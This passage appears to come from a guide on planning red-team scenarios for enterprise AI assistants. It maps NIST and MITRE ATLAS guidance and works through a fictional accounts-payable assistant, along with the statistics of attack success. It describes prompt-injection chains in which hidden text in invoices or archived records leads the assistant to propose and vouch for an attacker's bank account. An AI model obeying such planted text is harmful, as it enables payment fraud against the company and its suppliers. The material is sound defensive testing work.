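NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) supplies the motive that the ATLAS taxonomy lacks. The guide describes a hostile threat source by its capability (resources and skill), intent (what the attacker wants to achieve) and targeting (how deliberately the attacker has chosen this organisation). A fraud gang that sends the same invoice to ten thousand companies and a competitor that wants one contract could use the same prompt injection, but they would differ in how long they keep trying after the first failure.

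A risk assessment under the guide has four steps. The organisation prepares by setting the purpose and scope, conducts the assessment, communicates the results, and keeps them up to date. The second step consists of six tasks:

1. Identify the threat sources.
2. Identify the events they could cause.
3. Identify the weaknesses and conditions that would help them.
4. Determine how likely the events are to occur and do harm.
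5. Determine the size of the impact.
6. Combine likelihood and impact into a level of risk.

ATLAS is most useful for the second task. For the fifth, the guide covers harm to an organisation's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation. Checking the scenario against this list can show whether it has left out the unpaid supplier.

The last task uses sample tables with five levels, from very low to very high. Suppose a company rates the chance that criminals will try to misdirect a payment through its assistant as high. Before any test, it rates the chance that such an attempt would do harm as moderate. NIST's tables combine these into a moderate overall likelihood, which gives a moderate risk if the impact is high. If a red-team exercise then leads the company to raise the chance of harm to high, both the overall likelihood and the risk become high. The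 test result can therefore change the assessed risk, but the chance that criminals will try remains an estimate.

The levels are coarse, however. On NIST's scale of 0 to 100, moderate runs from 21 to 79. A team that read the scale as percentages would rate an attack moderate both before and after a new defence cut its success rate from 75% to 25%. Two risks rated high impact may also differ tenfold in financial loss. NIST offers the tables as examples that organisations can adapt, so a team can also record the attack success rate, the number of attempts and the estimated loss beside the label.

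The final step, keeping the assessment up to date, matters more for an AI assistant than it did for most software in 2012. When someone connects a new tool to the assistant, an attack chain that used to end in a misleading answer may now end with the assistant sending a message.

### When testing is a duty

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, the measures an organisation can use to protect its systems. Control CA-8 covers penetration testing, and its enhancement CA-8(2) covers red-team exercises. An organisation that adopts CA-8(2) must hold these exercises under rules of engagement. NIST leaves a blank in the text for the organisation to define the exercises, and a threat scenario is a good way to fill it.

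Not every organisation has to adopt the control. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an article by lawyers, notes that federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, require contractors to implement SP 800-53. Contractors do not have to implement every control in it. NIST's baselines, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, do not include CA-8(2), but FedRAMP added it to its own moderate and high baselines in 2023. A cloud provider selling an AI assistant to US agencies may therefore have to hold red-team exercises, while NIST's documents normally do not require them of a private company using the same assistant. Even where CA-8(2) applies, an exercise could satisfy its wording without testing the assistant.

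MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (2025) maps threats from ATLAS to the relevant SP 800-53 controls, and divides a system into its environment, AI platform, models and data. A red team can use the mapping to list the controls that should prevent or detect each step in its attack chain, then check during the exercise whether they did. This makes a failed attack more informative, because the team can record which control stopped it.

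The mapping is based on analysts' judgement and doesn't show that a control works against a given attack. It also predates the agent techniques that MITRE began adding to ATLAS in September 2025, so a team testing an agent has to extend it by hand.

NIST has been planning something similar in its project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls adjusted to one kind of system. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for five situations, including the use of a generative assistant, a single agent and several agents working together. These would save a company much of the work of deciding which controls matter for its assistant. The project had its own session at the January 2026 workshop recorded in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026), and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides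 for a May meeting, included it among related projects.

### The Cyber AI Profile

Many companies organise their security around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of outcomes such as detecting intrusions and recovering from them. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Cyber AI Profile, applies that list to AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome in each area.

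The focus areas help a team see when a scenario moves from one kind of problem to another. The poisoned e-mail in the Copilot case is an attack on an AI system. If the finance department then phones the supplier and reaches a criminal using a cloned voice, that is an attack using AI. Different people may be responsible for the two defences, and a scenario that includes both would show whether they work together. The priorities can help the team decide which defences to watch most closely, but they are proposals for organisations in general and do not replace the company's own estimate of its losses.

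The draft had a mixed reception. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025) that it lacked guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists other concerns from the January workshop, including the profile's stability over time and the need for a consistent AI taxonomy. Participants also wanted use cases. NIST took up part of Ruzzi's point in May with a working session on agentic AI.

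### Which documents were current in December 2026

The revision of AI RMF 1.0 appears to be unfinished, as NIST's page still described it as in progress in August 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of these is central to MAP 1.1, MAP 5.1, MEASURE 2.7 or MANAGE 1.2, so scenarios built on those subcategories will probably survive the revision, although the subcategories could be renumbered. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, still listed the framework, along with a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

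| Document | Latest known edition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 1.0, January 2023 | Current; revision in progress at last report |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | July 2024 | Final |
| Attack taxonomy (AI 100-2) | March 2025 | Final; successor in draft |
| Attack taxonomy (SP 2400-102) | 9 November 2026 | Public draft; comments close 18 December |
| Risk assessment guide (SP 800-30) | Revision 1, September 2012 | Final |
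| Security controls (SP 800-53) | Revision 5, September 2020, with later updates | Final |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Draft; no later draft known |
| Control overlays (COSAiS) | Concept paper, August 2025, with later working material | In development; no final overlay known |
| SAFE-AI | 2025 | MITRE report, not a NIST standard |

NIST also plans to adapt its incident-response guide, SP 800-61, to AI and to examine what AI systems should log, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Both would help a red team judge how defenders perform in an exercise. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, instead covers agents that exceed their limits without an attacker's instruction.

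### Expert consensus as evidence

NIST developed the AI RMF through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Vassilev and colleagues drew on a literature review, conversations with experts, and their own research. They describe NIST's guidance as "consensus-created" and voluntary. More than 6,500 people took part in the work on the Cyber AI Profile, according to SiliconANGLE.

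A process like this is good at catching omissions and producing terms that many people can use. A list of things to document before a test is unlikely to lack anything obvious if thousands of practitioners have looked at it. But agreement among experts does not show that following the advice makes an organisation safer. The participants may share untested assumptions, and they tend to come from organisations that can spare staff for workshops. The changes the White House ordered to the AI RMF did not come from new evidence about security incidents either.

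No published study appears to compare security incidents at organisations that follow these documents with incidents at similar organisations that do not. Such a study would be difficult because organisations choose whether to adopt voluntary guidance, and those that do may already have larger security teams. Better monitoring could also lead them to report more incidents, since they would notice attacks that others missed. Researchers would need to follow organisations from before they adopted the guidance and measure losses without relying on each organisation's own detection.

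Scenario builders can best use these documents as a structured set of questions. The table matches each scenario element to the document that helps most with it.

| Scenario element | Main source |
|---|---|
| System, purpose and users | AI RMF, MAP 1.1 |
| Affected parties | AI RMF, MAP 1.1; types of harm in SP 800-30 |
| Attacker's motive, resources and choice of target | SP 800-30 |
| Attacker's goal, access and knowledge of the system | Attack taxonomy (AI 100-2) |
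| Attack steps | ATLAS, with ATT&CK for conventional steps |
| Defences expected at each step | SP 800-53, through SAFE-AI; Cyber AI Profile for priorities |
| Size of loss | AI RMF, MAP 5.1, with the organisation's own figures |
| Likelihood and level of risk | SP 800-30 |
| Order of priority | AI RMF, MANAGE 1.2 |
| Reason to test | AI RMF, MEASURE 2.7; Generative AI Profile, MS-2.7-007; CA-8(2) where it is binding |
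| Acceptable level of risk | The organisation itself, under MAP 1.5 |
| Success criterion | None of these documents; the team derives it from the loss |

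## Building a scenario step by step for one enterprise assistant

A fictional food manufacturer uses an AI assistant in its accounts-payable department, which pays suppliers. The assistant reads every e-mail sent to a shared mailbox and searches company records for the matching contract and past invoices. When a supplier writes that it has changed banks, the assistant can propose new bank details, which take effect only if a clerk approves them. The company's figures are also invented, but the technique names and identifiers come from the July 2026 ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026).

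The closest documented precedent is Zenity's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (ATLAS case study AML.CS0026), which *AI Red Teaming* (Torkura, 2025) dates to August 2024. Unlike Copilot, the accounts-payable assistant starts work as soon as an e-mail arrives, so no employee has to ask it anything. However, the attacker has to get past a clerk whose job includes stopping this kind of fraud.

### Drawing the data flows

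The team starts by drawing every component that supplier data passes through, with an arrow for each transfer:

1. The mail gateway filters incoming messages and delivers them to the shared mailbox.
2. Each new message starts the assistant, which receives the text and any attachments.
3. The assistant searches the records store through a service account that can read but not write.
4. The assistant places a proposal in the change queue, with the new account number, a short summary and links to supporting documents.
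5. A clerk approves or rejects the proposal.
6. After an approval, the queue software writes the new number to the supplier file.
7. Every Friday the payment software reads the supplier file and prepares a payment list for the bank.

The team notes beside each arrow who can influence the content and which account performs the transfer. It then asks an experienced clerk to correct the drawing, because system documentation usually describes the intended route. The clerk may know, for example, what people do when the queue is down and a supplier must be paid that afternoon.

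In this case, the clerk adds an arrow from the mailbox to the records store, because a small program copies attachments across every night. An outsider's invoice therefore becomes a company record by morning. If the assistant later searches the records to check a new account number, it may find the attacker's document and treat it as confirmation.

The drawing also gives reason to doubt the approval step. The assistant reads the attacker's e-mail before writing the summary that the clerk reads, so a clerk who relies on that summary is not making an independent check.

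### Choosing the loss and the attacker

The team chooses a diverted payment as the loss. The company owes money to its packaging supplier but sends it to an account the attacker controls. The supplier receives $75,000 twice a month and would probably ask about missing payments after a month, so the team puts the loss at $150,000. A leak of contract prices would be a different loss and would need its own scenario, even if it began with the same e-mail.

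The attacker is a fraud group with no login and no accomplice inside the company. Its members can send e-mails, buy web domains and read whatever the company and its suppliers publish. They can adapt published prompt-injection methods but don't discover new software flaws. Their budget is two people for four weeks and $5,000, enough to subscribe to a similar assistant and practise on it.

Without these limits, a team that got stuck could assume a stolen administrator password and carry on, and its result would apply to a much stronger attacker. The budget also caps how many versions of the e-mail the team may try.

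A different attacker could cause the same loss without prompt injection. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a simulation in which attackers controlled a chief executive's mailbox and asked Copilot about pending transfers. Copilot found one for $247,500 awaiting final approval. The attackers then had it draft a message in the executive's style asking finance staff to change the receiving account. Barracuda sells e-mail security and staged the attack itself, so the simulation shows a plausible route but not how often criminals use it.

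The fraud group in the example starts without access to a mailbox, so this route belongs in a separate scenario, but it still affects the choice of controls. According to IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test*, the simulated attackers used forwarding rules to intercept confirmations, so a clerk who checked a change by replying to the e-mail could be writing to the attacker. The clerk could avoid this by phoning a number that was on file before the request arrived.

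### Filtering the catalogue

The team now turns to ATLAS and selects every platform except Predictive AI, because no fraud classifier is involved.

Filtering by maturity needs more care. A team that kept only Demonstrated and Realized techniques would lose AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), which MITRE labels Feasible. This technique covers false or malicious content in a data source that an agent searches, which describes the nightly archive problem well. MITRE adds that planting such content through a public-facing application may also count as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), which is Demonstrated. Much the same act can therefore pass or fail the filter depending on which entry the analyst chooses. It is safer to use maturity to decide which techniques to read first, and to reject techniques based on their preconditions.

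ATLAS has no separate field for preconditions, so the team has to work them out from each technique's description. Manipulate User LLM Chat History (AML.T0092) requires a victim's login tokens or access to the chat window, which this attacker lacks. Poisoning an agent's Memory (AML.T0080.000) requires an assistant that remembers earlier sessions, and this one doesn't. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) requires a tool that can send or write data where the attacker can read it, and the assistant can write only to the change queue.

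The team records the reason for each rejection. If the IT department later lets the assistant reply to suppliers, the last reason no longer applies and the team puts that technique back on the list.

### Ordering the attack chain

The chain is easiest to build backwards from the loss. The money goes to the wrong account only if the supplier file contains the wrong number. The number changes only if a clerk approves the assistant's proposal, and the assistant makes that proposal only if something it read led it to. The team continues until it reaches an action the attacker can take without help, such as buying a domain.

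MITRE describes the techniques in ATLAS and ATT&CK as complementary, and this chain needs both. The table includes ATT&CK identifiers where ATLAS links to them.

| Step and technique | Precondition | Expected trace | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the target: Search Open Websites/Domains (AML.T0095; ATT&CK T1593) | The assistant and the supplier's contract are public knowledge | None in the company's logs | Limit Public Release of Information (AML.M0000) |
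| 2. Buy a look-alike domain: Acquire Infrastructure (AML.T0008) | A name close to the supplier's is for sale | A public domain registration | A service that watches for look-alike domains |
| 3. Write the invoice and its hidden text: LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | The attacker can practise on a similar assistant | None in the company's logs | None that the company can apply |
| 4. Send it as the supplier: Impersonation (AML.T0073; ATT&CK T1656) and Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | The mail gateway accepts mail from the new domain | Gateway record of sender and attachment | Filter that holds mail from newly registered domains |
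| 5. The assistant follows the hidden text: LLM Prompt Injection, Triggered (AML.T0051.002) | A new e-mail starts the assistant, which reads the attachment | Stored copy of the full text the model received | Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020) on retrieved content |
| 6. The assistant proposes the change: AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | The proposal tool accepts an account number taken from an e-mail | Tool request and queue entry | Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components (AML.M0033) |
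| 7. The clerk approves: LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) | The clerk relies on the assistant's summary | Name, time and documents the clerk opened | Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (AML.M0029), with a call to a known number |
| 8. The company pays: Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | The Friday run takes place before anyone notices | Payment list and bank confirmation | Delay before the first payment to a new account |

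Each step should create a precondition for a later one, unless that precondition already existed at the company. If an early draft had the attacker learn the exact name of the proposal tool, the team would have to explain how, because an outsider can't question this assistant. The team could instead delete the step, because a hidden instruction can ask for a change of bank details in ordinary language, without naming the tool.

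Both the Indirect (AML.T0051.001) and Triggered forms of prompt injection in ATLAS fit step 5. The Triggered form covers injections that an event sets off, and MITRE gives incoming e-mails as an example of what can activate an agent. The team labels the step Triggered because no employee has to ask a question, and notes Indirect as an alternative so a later analyst can find the test under either name.

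Technique identifiers are also safer than tactic names for linking ATLAS to ATT&CK, because MITRE has split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in ATT&CK but not in ATLAS. The ATLAS file predates the October release of ATT&CK, so the team should check that the linked identifiers are still current.

The trace column lists what defenders can look for during the exercise. The team can use standard names from ATT&CK for the log sources. MITRE counts 106 data components in the Enterprise section of the October version, including Application Log Content and Network Traffic Flow. If an expected trace, such as the stored text at step 5, never appears, that is also a finding.

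Some controls depend on the model more than others. MITRE's Generative AI Guidelines (AML.M0021) include instructing the model to treat retrieved text as untrusted and to ask for human approval before risky actions. A successful injection may override both instructions. The change queue is harder to bypass because ordinary software enforces it regardless of what the model has read.

The nightly archive gives an attacker a second route to the same loss. The company might respond to the first route by disabling the proposal tool whenever the assistant is reading outside mail. An attacker can get around this type of control with Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094), which involves hiding instructions for the model to wait for a later event. An archived invoice could have a similar effect if the assistant found it days later and the software no longer marked it as coming from outside.

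When several routes lead to one loss, it helps to find the steps they share. MITRE (2026) did this in its investigation of the agent OpenClaw by mapping attack behaviour to ATLAS, drawing the resulting flow and identifying the chokepoint techniques that attackers rely on. Version 4 of its Attack Flow tool helps defenders turn evidence from incidents into connected diagrams, according to MITRE's *Blog Posts*. In the example, the direct route, the archive route and Barracuda's mailbox route all require someone to accept a new account number. Phoning the supplier to confirm the number would therefore protect against all three, while a better filter for hidden text would not stop an attacker using a stolen mailbox.

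### Fixing the success criterion

The team counts the attack as successful if Friday's payment list, when it is ready for release, shows the test account number for the test supplier. This is the last safe point, and the treasurer, who knows about the exercise, removes that line before sending the list. The team could have set the criterion earlier, at the assistant's proposal of the wrong account or the clerk's approval, but a proposal is too early because the clerk may reject it. Letting the money leave is unnecessary and would create work for the bank.

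Srivastava and colleagues recommend checking whether a red-team tool correctly distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones, since it can mistake either for the other. This check matters when a second model has to judge whether an answer was harmful. Checking a payment list requires no such judgement, because anyone can see whether it contains the number.

The team also records how far each failed attempt got, because an e-mail that the gateway blocked and a proposal that a suspicious clerk rejected provide evidence about different controls.

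The team also needs to send comparison invoices that openly request new bank details and contain no hidden text. The assistant is supposed to propose new details when a supplier asks for them, so a proposal alone doesn't prove that prompt injection worked. If clerks approve the change equally often with and without the hidden text, the company has an ordinary invoice-fraud problem, and improving the model would do little to solve it. If the hidden text makes the assistant report that company records confirm the new account, and clerks approve more often as a result, the assistant has made the fraud easier.

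Clerks would soon notice dozens of strange requests, so the team runs steps 5 and 6 many times on a copy of the assistant, with no clerk involved, and sends only a few messages through the whole process. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute has a similar sequence, with tests of individual prompts before tests of the entire system. The smaller the success rate the company needs to rule out, the more attempts the team needs to run.

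### Writing the test card

The test card contains what another team would need to repeat the exercise, apart from the working attack text.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Diverted supplier payment, direct e-mail route |
| Versions | ATLAS 2026.07; ATT&CK v20; assistant's model and settings on the test date |
| Attacker | Outside fraud group; no login; two people, four weeks, $5,000 |
| Starting state | Test supplier with a year of invoices and one unpaid bill |
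| Input | Invoice e-mail with placeholder INSTRUCTION-A |
| Comparison | Same e-mail without INSTRUCTION-A |
| Markers | Account number that belongs to the company; code HERON-17 |
| Success criterion | Marker account appears against the test supplier in the payment list ready for release |
| Partial results | Delivered; read; proposed; approved |
| Attempts | Number for each version, fixed in advance |
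| Stop at once if | The marker account appears against a real supplier, or the treasurer can't be reached on Friday |
| Clean-up | Delete test invoices from the mailbox, records store and search index; restore the supplier file |

INSTRUCTION-A is a placeholder for the real wording, which the team keeps in a restricted file because managers and auditors will circulate the card and the same text might work against other companies. The hidden text instructs the assistant to propose the marker account, describe it as confirmed and put HERON-17 in the proposal's reference field. If the code appears there, the assistant followed the hidden text. The clerk's screen doesn't display this field, because an odd word in the summary could make the clerk suspicious and distort the approval result.

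The marker account should be real, because a made-up number might fail the bank's format check and stop the attack for a reason that would not affect a criminal with a working account.

Clean-up has its own line on the card because planted prompts can stay in a system for a long time and affect several users and AI tools, as MITRE warns in its entry for Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application. The nightly archive makes that likely here, and a forgotten test invoice could still influence the assistant months later. The card leaves out legal authority and escalation, which belong in the rules of engagement.

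### Ranking the scenario against others

Suppose the company can afford one full exercise this year and has a second scenario in mind. In the second scenario, an attacker publishes a free connector between AI assistants and accounting software, keeps it harmless until many companies have installed it, and then releases an update that replaces suppliers' account numbers. The main ATLAS techniques are Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0115.002), AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109) and AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation (AML.T0110.001). The connector's own code does the damage, so the model doesn't have to follow any malicious instructions. The attack could redirect a large share of a month's payments, so the team estimates the loss at $4 million.

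A simple way to compare the scenarios is to multiply the expected number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the loss if it does.

| Scenario | Attempts a year | Success | Loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail, before the test | 20 | 2% | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Supply chain | 0.05 | 40% | $4,000,000 | $80,000 |
| E-mail, if the test raises success to 5% | 20 | 5% | $150,000 | $150,000 |

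The supply-chain scenario ranks higher on the first estimate, but the e-mail scenario overtakes it if the success rate exceeds about 2.7% ($80,000 ÷ (20 attempts × $150,000) ≈ 0.027). An increase of less than one percentage point would reverse the order.

The team arrived at its 2% estimate by guessing that half the e-mails would get past the gateway, that the assistant would propose the change for a fifth of those, and that a clerk would approve a fifth of the proposals (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02). If the exercise suggests that clerks approve half the proposals, the overall estimate rises to 5%, even though the assistant is no easier to fool than the team assumed.

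The attempt rates are even less reliable, because a red team can't measure them. Suppose the company thinks anywhere from 5 to 50 e-mail attempts a year is plausible. At a 2% success rate, the expected loss is between $15,000 and $150,000 a year. If supply-chain attempts occur between once a century and once a decade, the range is $16,000 to $160,000. The ranges are almost identical, so these inputs don't support a firm ranking of the two kinds of attack.

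The averages also don't show how often each attack succeeds or how much a single one costs. The first estimate implies one successful e-mail fraud every two and a half years and one successful supply-chain attack every 50 years. A company that could absorb a loss of $150,000 but might not survive one of $4 million has good reason to put the supply chain first, even if its average yearly loss is lower.

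*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) tries to build such considerations into a score. It argues that NIST's AI RMF sets out what organisations should do about risk but gives them no way to calculate that risk. Its method multiplies likelihood by impact and applies an exponential function that gives extra weight to severe outcomes. It then adjusts the result for factors such as context and technical exposure, and repeats the calculation in a simulation with varying inputs.

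The extra weight would help the company express its fear of the $4 million loss. But each adjustment needs another judgement, and a simulation can't correct a bad guess about how often criminals attack. The method's categories come from more than 1,200 recorded incidents, but neither those incidents nor the ATLAS maturity labels can supply that rate.

The order of tests also depends on what each exercise could change. A few days spent testing the approval step could raise the e-mail estimate from $60,000 to $150,000, which might persuade the company to pay for call-backs. No exercise would reveal whether a poisoned connector arrives once a decade or once a century, but the company can check whether its software installs updates without review, and fix that without staging an attack. It would therefore be reasonable to run the e-mail exercise first, even though the supply-chain scenario began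 at the top of the list.

### Four places to start

The team in the example began with the system and the loss. Other teams start with the catalogue, which is quicker and gives them documented techniques under names that auditors and suppliers may recognise. A team browsing the Agentic AI entries would soon find prompt injection and tool invocation, but not the nightly archive program or the Friday payment run, which exist only in this company. Starting from the catalogue also encourages teams to test one technique after another without asking what an attacker would gain.

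Intelligence about a named attacker gives a more realistic sequence. Microsoft describes a financially motivated group, Storm-2755, that hijacked users' sessions at Canadian organisations and then looked for payroll and human resources processes. A team that copied this group would steal a session and try to redirect salaries, and might discover that changes to employees' bank details don't go through an approval queue. It would be unlikely to send a poisoned invoice. Intelligence covers groups that investigators have already noticed, so it is of little use for anticipating attacks that a new assistant has just made possible.

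Starting from the loss keeps the exercise relevant to the business and lets the team consider every route to that loss, including a phone call that involves no AI. MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework, which describes how fraudsters behave, can help with the parts of such a scenario that ATLAS covers in little detail. However, people can only list losses they have thought of. Finance managers will mention stolen money, but they may not realise that the assistant could copy one supplier's confidential prices into a note that another supplier sees.

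A team can also check the system's design with STRIDE, a checklist developed at Microsoft. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Applying all six to this system's seven main components produces up to 42 questions. The team might find that the assistant's service account can write to the supplier file after all, which would let an attacker bypass the clerk, or that nobody logs who approved a change.

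STRIDE covers components thoroughly but doesn't show which of the 42 questions would matter to a criminal. It also has no obvious place for a clerk who trusts a confident summary. The clerk has the right to approve the change and does so through the proper screen, so the company loses its money even though each component works as designed. For this assistant, it is best to start with both the loss and the data flows. ATLAS can then supply the steps, and threat intelligence can show whether real criminals behave similarly.

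### OWASP's manual and MITRE's playbooks

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October, divides an engagement into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Most of the work on the accounts-payable scenario falls within the first three, before anyone sends an e-mail.

NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft that OWASP opened for comment in July. In the draft's mapping phase, testers chart the points where someone can reach or influence the system, along with its data flows and trust boundaries. They then apply known threat lists to the map to produce a test plan. This is close to the procedure above, which also starts with the system's design and then turns to the catalogue.

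The main difference is when the team identifies the loss. Under the manual, teams set objectives during planning but measure the consequences in the sixth phase, after the attacks. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a separate guide, also puts risk assessment after test execution. That order suits a team exploring an unfamiliar system, because it may not know what damage is possible until something breaks. For a payment system, the worst outcome is fairly obvious from the start, and naming it early keeps the team from spending its four weeks on attacks that don't lead to it. A team can combine the two approaches by naming the diverted payment as an objective in the manual's planning phase.

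The manual also covers matters that the test card leaves out. Its persistence phase tests whether an attack can outlast a single session by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. In the example, the nightly archive would become a separate test instead of a complication. The manual's metrics include pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This is often closer to a company's concern than the success rate for one e-mail, since a fraud group can send 20.

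In the final phase, testers pair every confirmed exploit with a way to detect it, such as a monitoring rule. They also add successful attacks to the automated checks that run whenever developers change the software. For the accounts-payable assistant, a rule could alert the finance manager when a proposed account number appears only in documents less than a week old. The manual is too new for anyone to know whether teams that follow it find more problems than other teams.

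MITRE's emulation playbooks address the narrower problem of repeating the same attack. Cunningham and Dotter report that the first ones include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. MITRE wrote the supporting code for Ansible, a tool that sets up computers from written instructions, so that users can choose which model to test. It plans to release the code publicly and add plugins for Caldera, its software for emulating attackers.

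This kind of playbook would suit steps 5 and 6 of the chain. If the company replaced the assistant's model, it could repeat those steps on a copy and compare the results with the earlier ones. The parts involving the clerk, the supplier file and the Friday payment run would still need a scenario written for this company and people to take part in it.

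## What a scenario test can prove: theory and statistics

Suppose the food manufacturer's red team sends its hidden-text invoice to a copy of the accounts-payable assistant, and the assistant proposes the attacker's account number. That one success proves that this part of the path exists under the test's conditions, which include the model version, the settings, the starting state and how much the team knew. The team needs no statistics for this conclusion, and 500 earlier failures would not weaken it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of red-teaming as an "existence proof" and distinguishes it from measurement.

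A failed attack shows much less than a successful one, only that one version of the attack did not work on one occasion. The company can settle some security questions without staging attacks. If the assistant's service account has no permission to write to the supplier file, software will block every attempt, whatever the model has read. An administrator can look up that permission, but there is no equivalent way to check whether a model will follow hidden text. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine contrasts this problem with SQL injection, for which developers have a dependable fix, and concludes that defenders can offer only "statistical security assurances" for AI. That seems right for the model, but it doesn't apply to every control around it.

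### How many failures are enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for language models that get many tries at the same task. At the company's first estimate, *p* = 2%, a fraud group that sends 50 e-mails has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64).

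By the same reasoning, a clean test can only put an upper bound on *p*. If *n* attempts all fail, the usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that result would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for more than about 30 attempts. After 60 failed attempts the bound is 4.9%, because a higher true rate would produce a clean run of 60 less than one time in 20. The probability that the true rate is below 4.9% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

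An attacker who makes 100 attempts, each with a 4.9% chance of success, has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows this chance for other test sizes, assuming the true rate equals the upper bound.

| Failed attempts in the test | Upper bound per attempt | Attacker with 20 attempts | Attacker with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% | 99.3% |
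| 300 | 1.0% | 18% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% |

The company expects about 20 e-mail attempts a year. To bring the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in the year below 5%, the team would need 1,169 test attempts without a success, or about 58 for each expected attack. The team could run that many on a copy of the assistant but not with a clerk. If the team sends three e-mails through the whole live process and all three fail, the upper bound on the chance that a single e-mail succeeds is still 63%, so the live part of the exercise can reveal a weakness but can hardly rule one out.

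Estimates based on only a few successes are nearly as imprecise. One success in 50 attempts gives an attack success rate of 2%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to about 11%.

### When attempts are not independent

These formulas assume that the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. Suppose the team's 60 attempts consist of six wordings sent ten times each. If the model's settings make it give nearly the same reply to the same text, the 60 attempts provide little more information than six would. Counting each wording once raises the upper bound from 4.9% to 39%.

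NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI testing, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. The two may differ, and they need different estimates of uncertainty. If the red team runs the same six wordings more times, it gets a better estimate for those six, but the extra runs help less in predicting how the assistant would respond to a wording the team didn't write. NIST wants evaluators to state which of the two they are estimating and which statistical assumptions they have made. Srivastava and colleagues suggest repeating the whole session as well, since attempts within one session may share conditions that change in the next.

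An average success rate can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. If two of 100 wordings always work and the other 98 never do, the average success rate is 2%. A fraud group that picks one wording at random and sends it 50 times has a 2% chance of success, but if it sends 50 different wordings, its chance is 75%. The formula gives 64%, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second. A team can spot this pattern only if it records results by wording.

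Schaeffer and colleagues explain how this variation affects large tests by reanalysing attacks on 159 harmful requests that a model should have refused. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of that chance over all requests usually falls more slowly, because a few requests have a tiny chance of success on each attempt and take a very large number of attempts to succeed.

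*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a forecasting method. It fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates of individual requests. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts is then roughly proportional to *N*^−α, where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. In one of the paper's simulations, α is 0.4 and the average success rate per attempt is 9%. If every request had that 9% chance, 100 attempts on each would break practically all of them. With the simulated spread, about a quarter would remain unbroken, and about 40% of that quarter would still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts on each.

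Success rates can grow at different speeds with repeated attempts, so an attack that looks worse after one attempt can look better after several. Feng and colleagues found such a reversal after 15 attempts. A team comparing two attacks, or two assistants, should therefore use the same number of attempts for both, based on how many the attacker could make. Huang and colleagues, for example, reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but Chouldechova and colleagues show that they used the best of 392 responses to each prompt for their own method and a single response for the rival. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success 98% of the time.

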